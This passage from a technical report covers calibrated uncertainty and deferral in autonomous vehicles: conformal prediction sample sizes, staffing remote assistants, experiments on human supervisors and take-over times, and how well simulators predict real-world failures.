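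4. At a new junction, the car keeps every answer that would score 0.7 or less, which means every answer with a confidence of at least 30%.

If the model gives 55% to "wait", 35% to "pull out" and 10% to "turn away", the car keeps the first two answers and defers because it can't rule out either. If the model gives 95% to "wait", only that answer is left and the car can act on it.

The method works because the new junction is one more example like the other 99. Its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it has a 90% chance of falling within the first 90, in which case the car keeps the true answer. This reasoning doesn't depend on the quality of the model. Conformal prediction can correct a model's confidence but can't supply information that the model lacks, so with random confidence figures the guarantee would still hold, but the car would keep answers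 at random, and enough of them to include the true one 90% of the time.

### How many examples a small error rate needs

An error rate of 10% is far too high for crossing a road. To guarantee at most 1 in 1,000, the engineers need the score at rank (n + 1) × 0.999, rounded up. There are only n scores, so (n + 1) × 0.999 can't exceed n, which means n must be at least 999. With 998 examples the rank is 998.001, which rounds up to 999, one place beyond the end of the list. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) treats the threshold as infinite in this case, so the car keeps every answer and defers at every junction.

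Guaranteeing an error rate of a requires at least 1/a − 1 examples. For a rate of one in a million, that means 999,999 examples, and someone has to establish the true outcome of each.

Even 999 examples give a weaker assurance than the engineers might expect. With that many, the threshold is the worst score on the list, which depends heavily on luck. The guarantee of 1 in 1,000 is an average over all the sets of examples the engineers might have collected, and they have only one. Angelopoulos and Bates give a formula for how the true error rate varies from set to set. With 999 examples, there is a 37% chance that it is above 1 in 1,000. To reduce that chance to 5% while still using the worst score as the threshold, the engineers need about 3,000 examples. This is the zero-failure bound of 3/n again, since a threshold set at the worst of n scores has held n times out of n.

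Angelopoulos and Bates suggest that about 1,000 examples are enough for most purposes. They assume a 90% target, for which a set of that size usually gives a true figure between 88% and 92%.

### Averages and particular situations

The guarantee applies to all crossings taken together. In the earlier invented example, dark signals made up 0.09% of crossings. A car could be wrong at every one of them and still meet an overall target of one error in 1,000 if it made almost no mistakes elsewhere. Barber and colleagues give a similar example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but may be wrong for every patient under 25, if they are right often enough for older ones.

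A patient would prefer a guarantee that holds for people exactly like them. Barber and colleagues describe earlier proofs that no useful method can provide one without assumptions about the data. Without such assumptions, nobody can rule out an abrupt change in outcomes for patients with exactly those characteristics, so the predicted range for a numerical outcome, such as a fall in blood pressure, would have to be infinitely wide on average.

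They then tried a weaker guarantee, covering every group that makes up at least some share d of all cases. A simple way to achieve it is to reduce the overall error rate to a × d. Even if every error then fell within one group of that size, the group's error rate would be no higher than a. But to guarantee 1 in 1,000 for every group that makes up at least one crossing in 1,000, the overall rate must be one in a million, which again requires 999,999 examples. Barber and colleagues proved that no method free of assumptions can do substantially better. Dark signals, at 0.09% of crossings, would still be slightly too rare for the guarantee to cover.

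Engineers can do better for groups they name in advance by calibrating each one separately. They would need 999 examples of dark junctions, which would take about 1.1 million ordinary crossings to collect. Junctions where an officer directs traffic make up 0.01% of crossings, so collecting the same number of examples would take about 10 million crossings. The car also has to identify which group a junction belongs to before it can apply the right threshold. Separate calibration does not help with situations that nobody listed.

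The error rate can also be higher than the overall rate at crossings where the car goes ahead without help. Suppose the engineers set the overall error rate at 10%, and the car is left with a single answer, and so acts, in half of all cases. If every error is in that half, the car is wrong in 20% of the cases where it acts. The engineers should therefore measure the error rate in those cases directly.

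### When conditions change

The argument about the 100 places also assumes that the new junction could have come anywhere in the order. This holds if the data are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them makes no difference to their probability. A power cut breaks this assumption because dark junctions become common and all appear at once.

When conditions change, the guarantee can weaken by at most the total variation distance between the old and new conditions, which is the largest difference between them in the probability of any event. If dark signals rise from 0.09% of crossings to 20% and nothing else changes, the distance is about 20 percentage points, so a guarantee of 99.9% could fall to 80%, as it would for the car that is wrong at every dark junction. But the engineers seldom know the distance. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) describes estimating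 it directly as impractical and proposes other ways to measure the loss.

If only the mix of situations changes, and the engineers know how it has changed, they can restore the guarantee by weighting the examples. In this power cut, each dark junction would count about 222 times as much as before. Suppose nine of the engineers' 10,000 examples are dark junctions. The method also gives weight to the new junction, because its score is unknown. At a dark junction that weight is about 2% of the total, far above the permitted 0.1%, so the threshold is infinite and the car defers at every dark junction. That is reasonable with only nine relevant examples, but it would send the assistants a great many requests. The method assumes that drivers at dark junctions behave as they did before, which may not be true several hours into a power cut.

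When conditions change gradually, engineers can give recent examples more weight. The guarantee then weakens by an amount that depends on how far conditions have moved. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) shows that this loss depends on how the model's errors change, so a new city that looks different does not weaken the guarantee if the errors there follow the same pattern. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) tightens the limit on the loss and gives an example in which the new limit supports a 90% guarantee where the older one supported none.

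*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) presents a method that makes no assumptions about how conditions change. It adjusts its working error rate after every prediction, becoming much more cautious after a miss and very slightly less cautious after a success. Over a long period, the share of misses approaches the target, however the data change. But the adjustment comes after the mistake, and the system must find out what really happened to make it. A strict target can also cause long periods of deferral. With a target of 1 in 1,000 and a step size of 0.005, a single miss makes the car keep every possible answer, and therefore defer, for about the next 800 decisions. And the long-run average can be on target even if most of the misses happen during one power cut.

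Another approach is to detect unfamiliar inputs and defer on them. Conformal methods can calibrate such a detector, but Angelopoulos and Bates show that the guarantee covers only false alarms. Engineers can ensure that the detector flags no more than, say, 1% of familiar inputs. How many unfamiliar inputs it catches depends on how well its measure of strangeness distinguishes them from familiar ones, which calibration on familiar data cannot establish.

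### What deferral achieves

Suppose the estimates are good and, for illustration, that the selective system from the start of this section makes a million decisions. It flags 1% of them, or 10,000, as doubtful. It errs on one in 100,000 of the others, or about 10 errors. On the flagged decisions, it would err 20% of the time and a person would err 2% of the time.

| Response to the 10,000 flagged decisions | Errors on flagged decisions | Errors in total | Stops |
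|---|---|---|---|
| The system carries on | 2,000 | about 2,010 | 0 |
| A person decides | 200 | about 210 | 0 |
| The system stops | 0 | about 10 | 10,000 |

Asking a person about only 1% of the decisions removes about 90% of all errors. The same person reviewing 10,000 decisions picked at random would have found only about 20 errors. Good calibration and sharpness together therefore make the person about a hundred times more useful per decision reviewed. The person is still needed because the uncertainty estimate shows where the system is likely to be wrong but doesn't provide the right answer.

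The person would become unnecessary if the system alone could reduce its error rate on flagged decisions to 2%, or if stopping caused little enough harm or delay. Replacing the person with automatic stops avoids 200 errors but adds 10,000 stops, or 50 for each error avoided. That is worthwhile if an error means a fatal crash and a stop means a short delay, but not if an error means taking the wrong lane. Stops can also do serious harm. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of autonomous vehicles that stopped and blocked traffic or emergency crews. If more than one stop in 50 did as much harm as an error, stopping would be worse than asking a person.

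The table depends on two figures that could easily be wrong. One is the person's 2% error rate, which assumes they have enough time and information to judge a scene they have only just been shown. If they erred as often as the system, asking them would not reduce errors. The other is the error rate on unflagged decisions, which no person sees. If a change in conditions raised it from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, there would be 990 unflagged errors, nearly five times as many as the person makes. By the 3/n bound, the engineers would need about 300,000 error-free unflagged decisions from the new conditions to support the original figure.

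### How many people it takes

A person can help only if one is available. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). The fleet had grown to 4,488 by late November, according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). How often the cars request help is not public. All seven companies that a US senator questioned refused to disclose it, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, so the request rates below are illustrative too.

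If each request takes 30 seconds, 70 assistants can answer 140 a minute. When each of 3,000 cars asks once an hour, they send 50 requests a minute, and the assistants are idle most of the time. When each asks every ten minutes, they send 300 a minute, more than twice what the assistants can handle. The queue would eventually level off, because a car waiting for an answer sends no new requests, but by then about 1,600 cars would be standing still, each waiting about 11 minutes.

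Call centres plan for this with the Erlang C formula, which Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, applied to remote operators. Let N be the number of staff and A the average number who would be busy if nobody ever had to queue. The chance that a request has to wait is

P(wait) = T / (1 + A + A²/2! + … + Aᴺ⁻¹/(N − 1)! + T), where T = (Aᴺ/N!) × N/(N − A)

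At 50 requests a minute, A is 25 and practically no requests wait. At 120 a minute, A is 60 and about 15% wait, for three seconds on average. At 140 a minute, A equals N and the queue grows without limit. The service therefore works well until it nears capacity, then deteriorates very quickly.

In normal conditions, sharing remote staff among many cars saves a lot of labour. *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (Hickert, Yan and Wu, 2024) modelled remote supervision of cars joining traffic at 1,097 motorway merges in California. Remote supervision needed over 99% fewer people than putting a supervisor in every car. Goodall calculated that 19,072 remote operators working in shifts could support all driving in the United States, if each vehicle needed five minutes of help once every 397 hours.

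These savings rely on cars needing help at different times. Goodall estimated that about 147,000 vehicles are moving in Boston at any moment. If an emergency made them all ask for help at once, the operators for the whole country could not cope with that one city. In *Beyond Safety Drivers*, Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019) calculated the staffing needed when requests arrive in batches. Doubling the number of separate incidents requires less than twice the staff, because busy and quiet moments partly cancel out, but doubling the size of each batch requires exactly twice the staff. Planners who account for batches only by raising the average request rate will hire too few people.

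For example, 500 requests spread over an hour come to about eight a minute, which five or six assistants could handle with little delay. If all 500 arrive at once, 70 assistants need more than three and a half minutes to clear them, and answering them all within 30 seconds would take 500 assistants. Requests tend to arrive together because the cars share software and, in a power cut like San Francisco's, become uncertain for the same reason. Better calibration would not prevent the surge, since a well-calibrated fleet should become less confident in unusual conditions.

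The 30 seconds may not hold either. In a simulated road-works task, *Introducing ROADS* (2025) found that operators left requests unattended for longer as the number of simultaneous requests rose from one to four. Stationary cars can also block one another, so assistants have to free them in the right order. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, noticed this problem in pictures of the San Francisco power cut.

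Companies can reduce the load on assistants by letting cars continue processing the situation while they wait for an answer. Waymo stated in a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before an assistant answers. If the cars withdrew four out of five requests before anyone opened them, 300 requests a minute would fall to 60, which 70 assistants could easily handle. Cars may not be able to withdraw as many during a city-wide failure, when the cause of their uncertainty persists.

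Calibration also helps the assistants decide which requests to answer when they can't answer them all. Suppose the cars send 300 requests a minute, the assistants can answer 140, and cars that get no answer carry on by themselves. If the assistants choose at random, the other 160 requests produce about 32 errors a minute at the 20% error rate. But suppose that, based on the confidence figures, half of the requests have a 35% chance of error and half have a 5% chance. If the assistants take the riskiest 140, the remaining 160 produce about 11 errors a minute.

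## Experiments on people who supervise automated systems

The deferral example in the previous section used an invented human error rate of only 2% on flagged decisions. Psychologists have spent decades measuring how well people supervise machines, and their results give a rough idea of the performance a substitute has to match.

### More automation and worse recovery

Many researchers expect a trade-off called the lumberjack effect, after the saying "the higher the trees are, the harder they fall". Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), give the example of a system that helps surgeons find their way around the body. A more automated version should make surgeons faster and more accurate while it works, but leave them worse off when it fails.

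The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis that three of the same researchers co-wrote. It combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A hospital system that only flags abnormal symptoms has a low degree of automation. One that also makes a diagnosis has a higher degree, and one that chooses and delivers the drug has a higher degree still.

Few of the original papers reported the size of their effects, so the researchers used a rank correlation, Kendall's tau. It is +1 if every increase in automation goes with a higher score, −1 if every increase goes with a lower one, and 0 if there is no consistent pattern.

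| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situational awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

The averages combine mixed results. Awareness fell with more automation in five of the 11 experiments, stayed the same in four and rose in two. The trade-off was strongest where the automation went from analysing information to choosing what to do. The correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90 there, although the individual results suggest this figure comes from only two experiments.

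Rankings also can't measure how much worse people become. A correlation of −0.34 could reflect a few extra mistakes or a great many. Even a large loss of oversight need not make the system as a whole less safe. In a hypothetical example, a basic aid leaves two errors in every 1,000 routine tasks and an advanced one leaves only one. When the aid breaks down, people mishandle 20% of cases with the basic version and 60% with the advanced one. If either aid breaks down once in 1,000 tasks, a million tasks produce about 2,200 errors with the basic aid and 1,600 with the advanced one. If they break down once in 200 tasks, the totals are about 3,000 and 4,000, and the basic aid is safer. The value of the lost oversight therefore depends on how often the aid breaks down.

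### Professional crews in nuclear control rooms

All but four of the 18 experiments used students as participants. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study control rooms, doubted that the results applied to professionals doing complicated work. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), they re-examined four experiments in nuclear plant simulators. In one of them, automation took the plant from a cold start to half power, and the operators helped when something failed. The researchers searched for moments when crews had lost track of events and found 17 probable ones, but not the drop in performance they had expected.

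Another of the four experiments automated the plant's written procedures. Routine work became more efficient, with no measurable effect on awareness, workload or how participants handled failures. Jamieson and Skraaning acknowledged that most participants were engineers rather than licensed operators, that they worked alone instead of in crews, and that they didn't have to use the automation.

Stronger evidence came from licensed crews carrying out realistic procedures in a full-scale simulator. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, reported that the crews' awareness rose with the degree of automation, and that their workload and handling of failures did not change in the way the lumberjack effect predicts. In 2018 they had tabulated five experiments on realistic work, none of which found that awareness fell as automation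 increased.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had tested the wrong kind of failure. The automation guided operators through procedures, but the failure was in a plant valve. Since the automation kept working, a more capable version could well have helped. They also objected to the measure of awareness, which tested whether operators knew which readings were important. An operator can know that the state of a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The experiment had only eight crews in each condition, so it might have missed a real effect. The operators' own ratings did suggest that they felt more out of the loop as automation increased.

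Jamieson and Skraaning had already defended their awareness measure by saying that it had worked in another experiment at the same laboratory. In a reply to another critic, they also objected more generally that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so results from simple tasks may not predict what happens in a control room.

The objection about the valve seems the most important one here. The crews showed that trained people can stay aware of a plant while automation does much of the work, which is encouraging for a remote assistant who has to understand a blocked junction. But the crews weren't asked to catch the automation's mistakes. The meta-analysis covers failures of the automation itself, but its recovery figures come from complete breakdowns, which are hard to miss. Those figures may not apply when a car mistakes a dead traffic signal for a working one, because the car carries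 on as if nothing were wrong.

### Take-over times on the road

A driver who becomes aware of a problem has to act within seconds. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies containing 520 average take-over times, almost all from driving simulators. It defined take-over time as the time from a request to take over, or a visible hazard, to the driver's response with the brake, steering wheel or a button.

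Drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent, when they weren't holding a device or looking at another task, and when the request to take over came as a sound or vibration. They were also faster if they had already taken over at least once in the same experiment. Age had no consistent effect.

Drivers' response times vary widely between experiments. Zhang and colleagues cite one in which drivers took 0.87 seconds on average to brake for an obvious red stop sign, and another in which they took 19.8 seconds to respond when given a 60-second countdown. At 108 km/h, a car travels 26 metres in 0.87 seconds and 594 metres in 19.8 seconds. Eriksson and Stanton's earlier review of 25 studies, which Zhang and colleagues also cite, found an average of 2.96 seconds, or 89 metres at the same speed.

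Eriksson and Stanton's figures can be used to work out whether an average driver could stop. In the table, the car is assumed to keep going at 30 metres a second until the driver responds.

| Warning before the obstacle | Average take-over time | Distance covered by then | Distance left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds (90 m) | 1.14 s | 34 m | 56 m |
| 4 seconds (120 m) | 2.05 s | 62 m | 58 m |
| 6 seconds (180 m) | 2.69 s | 81 m | 99 m |
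| 7 seconds (210 m) | 3.04 s | 91 m | 119 m |

If the car slows by 5 metres per second every second, it needs 90 metres to stop. With three or four seconds' warning, the average driver would still hit the obstacle at about 18 metres per second unless they steered around it. With seven seconds' warning, a driver would have to take over within four seconds to stop in time. The average driver did, but someone a little over one second slower would not stop in time.

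Slower drivers therefore matter more than the average one. Zhang and colleagues found that takeover times varied more in conditions where the average was longer. In *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020) warned that individual drivers could have taken much longer than the averages suggest, and described collisions as outliers in the distribution. They added that the meta-analysis had measured how quickly people took over, not how well they drove afterwards.

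Drivers also partly choose how long they take to take over. Liang (2025), summarising the meta-analysis, notes that people given more time tend to use it and take over better as a result, so a fast response may just be a hasty one. Among the earlier reviews that Zhang and colleagues discuss, one considered less than seven seconds too short for a fully distracted driver and another thought ten seconds adequate. To give ten seconds' warning at this speed, the car's sensors have to detect the problem from 300 metres away. *Revisiting Direct Control* (Kuczma, Tadeja and Nowicki, 2026) used a test vehicle for remote driving whose lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) has a maximum range of 200 metres, which would give less than seven seconds. This supports the doubt that Schneider and colleagues raised about relying on a standby driver.

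Drivers' awareness also depends on what they do while the car drives itself. According to *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of earlier experiments, drivers are less aware than in manual driving when they turn to other tasks, and high automation makes it easier to do so. For partial automation, where the driver is supposed to keep watching, Vasta and Biondi's *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (2025) describes earlier findings as mixed, with some studies reporting many more glances away from the road and others not.

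### Monitoring and driving from a distance

A remote overseer relies on whatever the vehicle transmits, so much of the recent research is about displays. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, tested whether vibrations could help overseers. Eighteen students and research staff aged 24 to 35 monitored a simulated car in some trials and a simulated drone in others. They watched camera views on three large screens, wore a vest with 40 small vibrating motors while the screens were off, or used both the screens and the vest.

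Each trial began with about ten seconds of uneventful travel. Then an alert sounded and up to three vehicles closed in at 15 metres a second from about 50 metres away. The vest vibrated at points matching their directions. Participants had unlimited time to report how many vehicles had approached, from where and in what order, and then rated their own awareness and workload. Everyone did three trials in each of the six conditions.

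The awareness score adds ratings of understanding and available attention and subtracts ratings of how demanding the situation was.

| What participants had | Awareness, car | Awareness, drone | Workload, car | Workload, drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screens only | 21.3 | 16.0 | 4.7 | 5.4 |
| Vest only | 23.7 | 21.5 | 4.6 | 5.5 |
| Both | 25.5 | 21.5 | 4.8 | 5.8 |

Wang and colleagues concluded that the vest raised awareness without adding to workload, but the experiment had little power to detect a small change in workload. The drone was harder to monitor than the car, probably in part because threats could come from 14 positions at three heights instead of eight at ground level.

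The awareness result is also odd, because people with no picture rated their awareness higher than people with four camera views did. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which this type of rating followed people's confidence more closely than their knowledge. They analysed the ratings rather than the accuracy of the reports, so the vest may have made participants feel better informed than they were. The simulator also supplied the exact position of every vehicle. On a real road, the vest would depend on the car's sensors and software, and it would not vibrate for a fire hose that the car failed to detect.

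Kuczma and colleagues had eighteen volunteers steer a real, car-sized electric vehicle remotely around a 40-metre course in a car park. Most were students with little or no experience of remote driving. They parked the vehicle, made a tight turn, drove through a chicane and stopped at a line. Each did one lap with ordinary camera views, one with a lidar image seen from above and one with a combination of the two.

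| View | Lap time | Collisions per lap | Distance from stop line | Workload (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 149 s | 1.5 | 45 cm | 43 |
| Lidar | 168 s | 1.9 | 28 cm | 48 |
| Both | 144 s | 1.6 | 27 cm | 35 |

Participants found the combined view the easiest to use. It was significantly faster and less tiring than lidar alone, but not clearly faster or less tiring than the cameras. The differences in collisions were small enough to be due to chance. Kuczma and colleagues still conclude that the combined view maximises safety margins, which is hard to reconcile with more than one and a half collisions a lap. They also removed extreme values as unrepresentative before calculating these figures. This is common when comparing displays, but extreme manoeuvres matter most for safety.

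The conditions were favourable in some ways, since the control station was in the same car park and the video link added at most 25 milliseconds of delay. Nobody drove the course from inside the vehicle, so the experiment can't show how many of the collisions were caused by driving remotely. It also tested remote driving, which most remote staff at a driverless taxi company don't do. Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*, describe remote assistance as including tasks such as identifying an object or interpreting another road user's hand signals, which someone could do well even if they drove badly with a joystick.

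Unlike the road-works simulation described earlier, neither experiment had one person supervising several vehicles at once. Waymo has 70 assistants for 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles each. An assistant who tried to watch all of them in turn could give each one about 1.4 seconds of attention a minute. At that ratio, assistants can answer requests for help, but they can't notice an error in a car that hasn't sent a request.

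### When a person and an AI decide together

An overseer can make the result worse even with plenty of time. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, and results were better in tasks that involved creating something.

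Whether people and AI did better together than either did alone depended heavily on which was more accurate to begin with. In one experiment on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. The people in the bird experiment seem to have known enough to tell when the AI was wrong.

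A little algebra shows how demanding this is. Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions and is right with probability a. A person reviews each answer and reverses a wrong one with probability c and a right one with probability s. Together they are right with probability

a(1 − s) + (1 − a)c

This is higher than a only if c/s is greater than a/(1 − a). For an AI that is right 73% of the time, the person must be more than 2.7 times as likely to reverse a wrong answer as a right one, and for one that is right 99.8% of the time, more than 499 times as likely. So as a system improves, a person who reviews everything it does soon introduces more errors than they fix, unless they are extremely good at telling its wrong answers from its right ones.

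Deferral makes the person's task much easier. The system in the previous section was right on 80% of the decisions it flagged, so the ratio only has to exceed 4 for those decisions.

People still add a lot in some settings. Wang and colleagues cite a comparison by Robinson and colleagues in which teams that included people did better than fully autonomous robots in 16 real-world search and rescue missions. A collapsed building is much less predictable than a hotel review, so autonomous robots have more to gain from human help there.

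### What volunteers in short sessions can't show

Participants in Wang and colleagues' experiment met 18 hazards in under two hours, each announced by a sound, but real supervisors wait much longer. Endsley (2018), in *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction*, lists Californian test figures in which Waymo's cars travelled 5,596 miles per disengagement (a switch from automated to manual control) in 2017. At 25 miles an hour, that is one disengagement about every 224 hours, or nearly six weeks of full-time work. Under what Endsley calls the automation conundrum, the more reliable the automation is, the less likely its overseers are to be aware of critical information and able to take over.

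A simulator session of an hour or two can't reproduce the boredom of long, uneventful supervision, or show what happens to a driver's skills after years of little use. Because people take over faster after a recent take-over, experiments that repeat the event probably make drivers seem quicker to respond than they would be in everyday driving. Participants also can't be hurt in a simulator, which may make them more relaxed about looking away or less prone to panic.

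Other differences favour professionals, who have training, colleagues and a job to lose. Over the years they also learn which conditions tend to confuse a particular system, something volunteers can't do when they meet an unfamiliar system and a randomly timed failure. The nuclear crews may have done well partly for this reason. It is therefore hard to say whether laboratory results overstate or understate the loss of oversight in long-term professional work.

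Small experiments also provide little evidence about rare mistakes. Even if all 324 of Wang and colleagues' trials had ended with a perfect report, the 3/n bound would allow an error rate of nearly 1 in 100.

### Replacing weak overseers or helping them

These results suggest that human overseers would be easy to replace in emergencies at speed, where they often perform so poorly that even a fairly simple system could do better. At 30 metres a second, a vehicle travels 15 metres before a system that reacts in half a second starts to brake, and 89 metres before a driver with an average take-over time takes control. The evidence is much weaker for unforeseen situations, because experimenters have to choose the failure in advance and usually choose one that they can repeat for every participant. The search and rescue missions suggest that people are harder to replace in those situations.

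Others blame the design of the equipment. Endsley recommends that displays show what the automation is doing, why, what it will do next and how close it is to its limits. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) makes a similar case with aviation examples in which the cockpit did not convey to the crew what the autoflight system was doing. Slides published by NASA also recommend transparency to reduce the extra problems that high automation causes when it fails.

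Some experiments support this. Audible and vibrating take-over requests make drivers take over sooner, and the combined view made remote driving less tiring than lidar alone. But a take-over request only helps if the system detects that it needs one. An overseer who relies on alerts therefore depends on the same self-monitoring as a car that stops by itself, and both will miss an error that the software makes with high confidence.

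Camera pictures partly avoid this problem, since a person can see a fire hose that the software has overlooked. But the person has to be looking at the time, and one person can watch one vehicle but not 43. Companies that want this protection would have to give up much of the labour saving that makes remote supervision attractive.

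## Experiments that compare simulators and digital twins with reality

Simulated tests can make up for weaker oversight only if a car that passes them also behaves safely on the road. Many researchers have worked on the reality gap, the difference between simulation and the real world, but few have traced its effects from simulated images through to crashes. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026) reviews 235 peer-reviewed studies, selected from 4,195 publications, that measured the gap or tried to reduce it. Of these, 76% tried to reduce it, and 94% reported some form of validation or measurement.

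A study could count toward the 94% by showing that its simulated images look more like photographs, so the figure is less reassuring than it sounds. Lambertenghi and colleagues sort the measures into four families: what the sensors pick up, how the driving software behaves, how the vehicle moves, and safety outcomes such as collisions. Only 61 studies used measures from more than one family, and three used all four. Just 34 studies looked at safety outcomes, while 107 compared sensor data or perception.

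Using several measures matters because not every flaw in a simulator affects the result of a test. A car may drive the same way even if the simulated tarmac looks unrealistic. But if the simulator leaves out a braking delay of 0.05 seconds, a car travelling at 10 metres a second will stop half a metre further on than predicted, which could turn a near miss into a collision. To find out which flaws matter, researchers have to trace their effects on the car's behaviour and then on whether it passes the test.

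A simulator creates false confidence when a car passes a test in simulation but fails it in reality, which can put a dangerous system on the road. It creates a false alarm when the car fails only in simulation, which wastes engineers' time and may delay a safe system. Lambertenghi and colleagues want researchers to run the same tests in both settings and publish how often each kind of disagreement occurs.

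### A hesitating pedestrian on a test track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, ran an experiment of this kind at GoMentum Station, a test site in California. They used laser scans and photographs to build a virtual copy of its streets, which they called a digital twin although it received no new data. In the simulation, a car turned right while a pedestrian started to cross, stopped partway and then walked on. A program varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before stopping and how long they hesitated. A run counted as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other, which happened in about 2% of 1,294 simulated runs.

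The team then repeated seven of the cases with a real car, which ran the open-source driving software Apollo, and a dummy on a moving platform. Two cases had been unsafe in simulation, three had been safe but had settings close to those of unsafe cases, and two had been comfortably safe. Track testing is slow. About eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half day to complete 23 runs.

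| Result in simulation | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 5 | 3 |
| Safe | 1 | 14 |

On the track, 62.5% of the runs based on unsafe cases were unsafe, including one in which the car hit the dummy, and 93.3% of the runs based on safe cases were safe. For finding faults, this is a very good result for a day's work. The unsafe cases followed no simple pattern, so the team would have struggled to pick them out by hand.

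The result is much weaker as evidence of safety. With one failure in 15 runs, the 95% upper limit on the rate of false confidence is about 28%, even if the runs were independent. A far lower rate would still matter, because nearly all the cases were safe in simulation. If only 1% of those roughly 1,268 cases were unsafe on the track, the simulator would have missed about 13 dangerous cases. That is almost as many as the 16 it would have found if 62.5% of its 26 unsafe cases were dangerous in reality. At the observed rate of one in 15, it would have missed about 85. That rate is probably too pessimistic for the whole set, since the team chose some cases because they were close to the unsafe ones, and none of the five runs of comfortably safe cases went wrong.

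In the one case where the simulation missed a danger, the simulated car stayed 5.85 metres from the pedestrian. The real car came within 1.94 metres on its first attempt, then stayed about 6 metres away on the next two. In another case, the closest distance varied from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five attempts. A single simulated run can't represent that spread, however accurate the simulator is. Some of the variation came from the equipment, because a crew member had to start the pedestrian dummy by hand when a timer ran out.

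To remove this source of error, Fremont and colleagues simulated several track runs five more times each, using the actual timings from the track. The simulated car still turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not properly model a slight uphill slope. The five simulations of each run also differed. The simulator always gives the same output for the same input, so the variation must have come from Apollo or its connection to the simulator. The team concluded that the simulator was not yet accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car without track tests.

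The recordings also helped to explain the six unsafe runs. In the run that ended in a collision, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second beforehand. In four others it kept switching between giving way and going ahead, and in the remaining run it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. This experiment covered only one scenario, but engineers can look for the same faults in others.

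### Asking a second simulator

Engineers can check one simulator's results against another's in case the first is wrong. Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023), in *Two is Better Than One*, call two simulators used this way "digital siblings". They tested three neural networks that keep a car in its lane. Each network had two versions, one trained on ordinary simulated images and one on images that another network had made more lifelike. A search program generated winding roads in two simulators, Udacity and BeamNG, and the car failed if it left its lane.

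The team grouped the roads by features such as the number and sharpness of their bends, then multiplied the two simulators' failure rates for each group. On one group of roads with three bends, the car failed in one simulator but not in the other, so the combined failure rate was zero. The car in the reference system drove those roads successfully, so multiplying the rates had removed a false alarm.

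Together, the sibling simulators predicted failures better than either did alone in four of the six comparisons, though the improvement was usually modest. For one version of Dave-2, a network designed by Nvidia, the correlation with the reference failure rates was 0.71 for the pair and 0.65 for the better simulator alone. For one version of another network, the pair's correlation was lower than either simulator's.

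The experiment used a third simulator as the reference, not a physical car. This simulator modelled an electric car at one-sixteenth of full size. The experiment supports the idea that two simulators can help to predict the results of a more specialised one, but it does not show how well any of the three would predict a real car's failures.

Multiplying the failure rates also makes engineers less likely to report a failure, which is risky if no human is overseeing the system. Suppose each simulator misses 20% of real failures, and their mistakes are independent. Engineers who count a failure only when both simulators show it will miss 36% of real failures. If they count it when either simulator shows it, they will miss only 4%, but they will have more false alarms to investigate. If both simulators miss the same 20%, perhaps because neither includes a fire hose across the road, the second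 one catches no additional failures. Lambertenghi and colleagues also point out that agreement between simulators does not imply agreement with reality.

Disagreement between simulators is still informative. Biagiola and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which two industrial simulators gave conflicting results for the same pedestrian detection system. At least one of the results must have been wrong for a real car, and an engineer with only one simulator would have had no warning.

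### Learned world models

Programmers build an ordinary simulator from explicit rules about how objects move and how cameras work. A world model is a neural network that learns from recordings to predict what a machine's cameras will show after each action. In driving, 41 of the studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues examined used generative methods to create or alter sensor data and scenes. Research that tests whole world models as substitutes for real trials is further along for robot arms than for driving.

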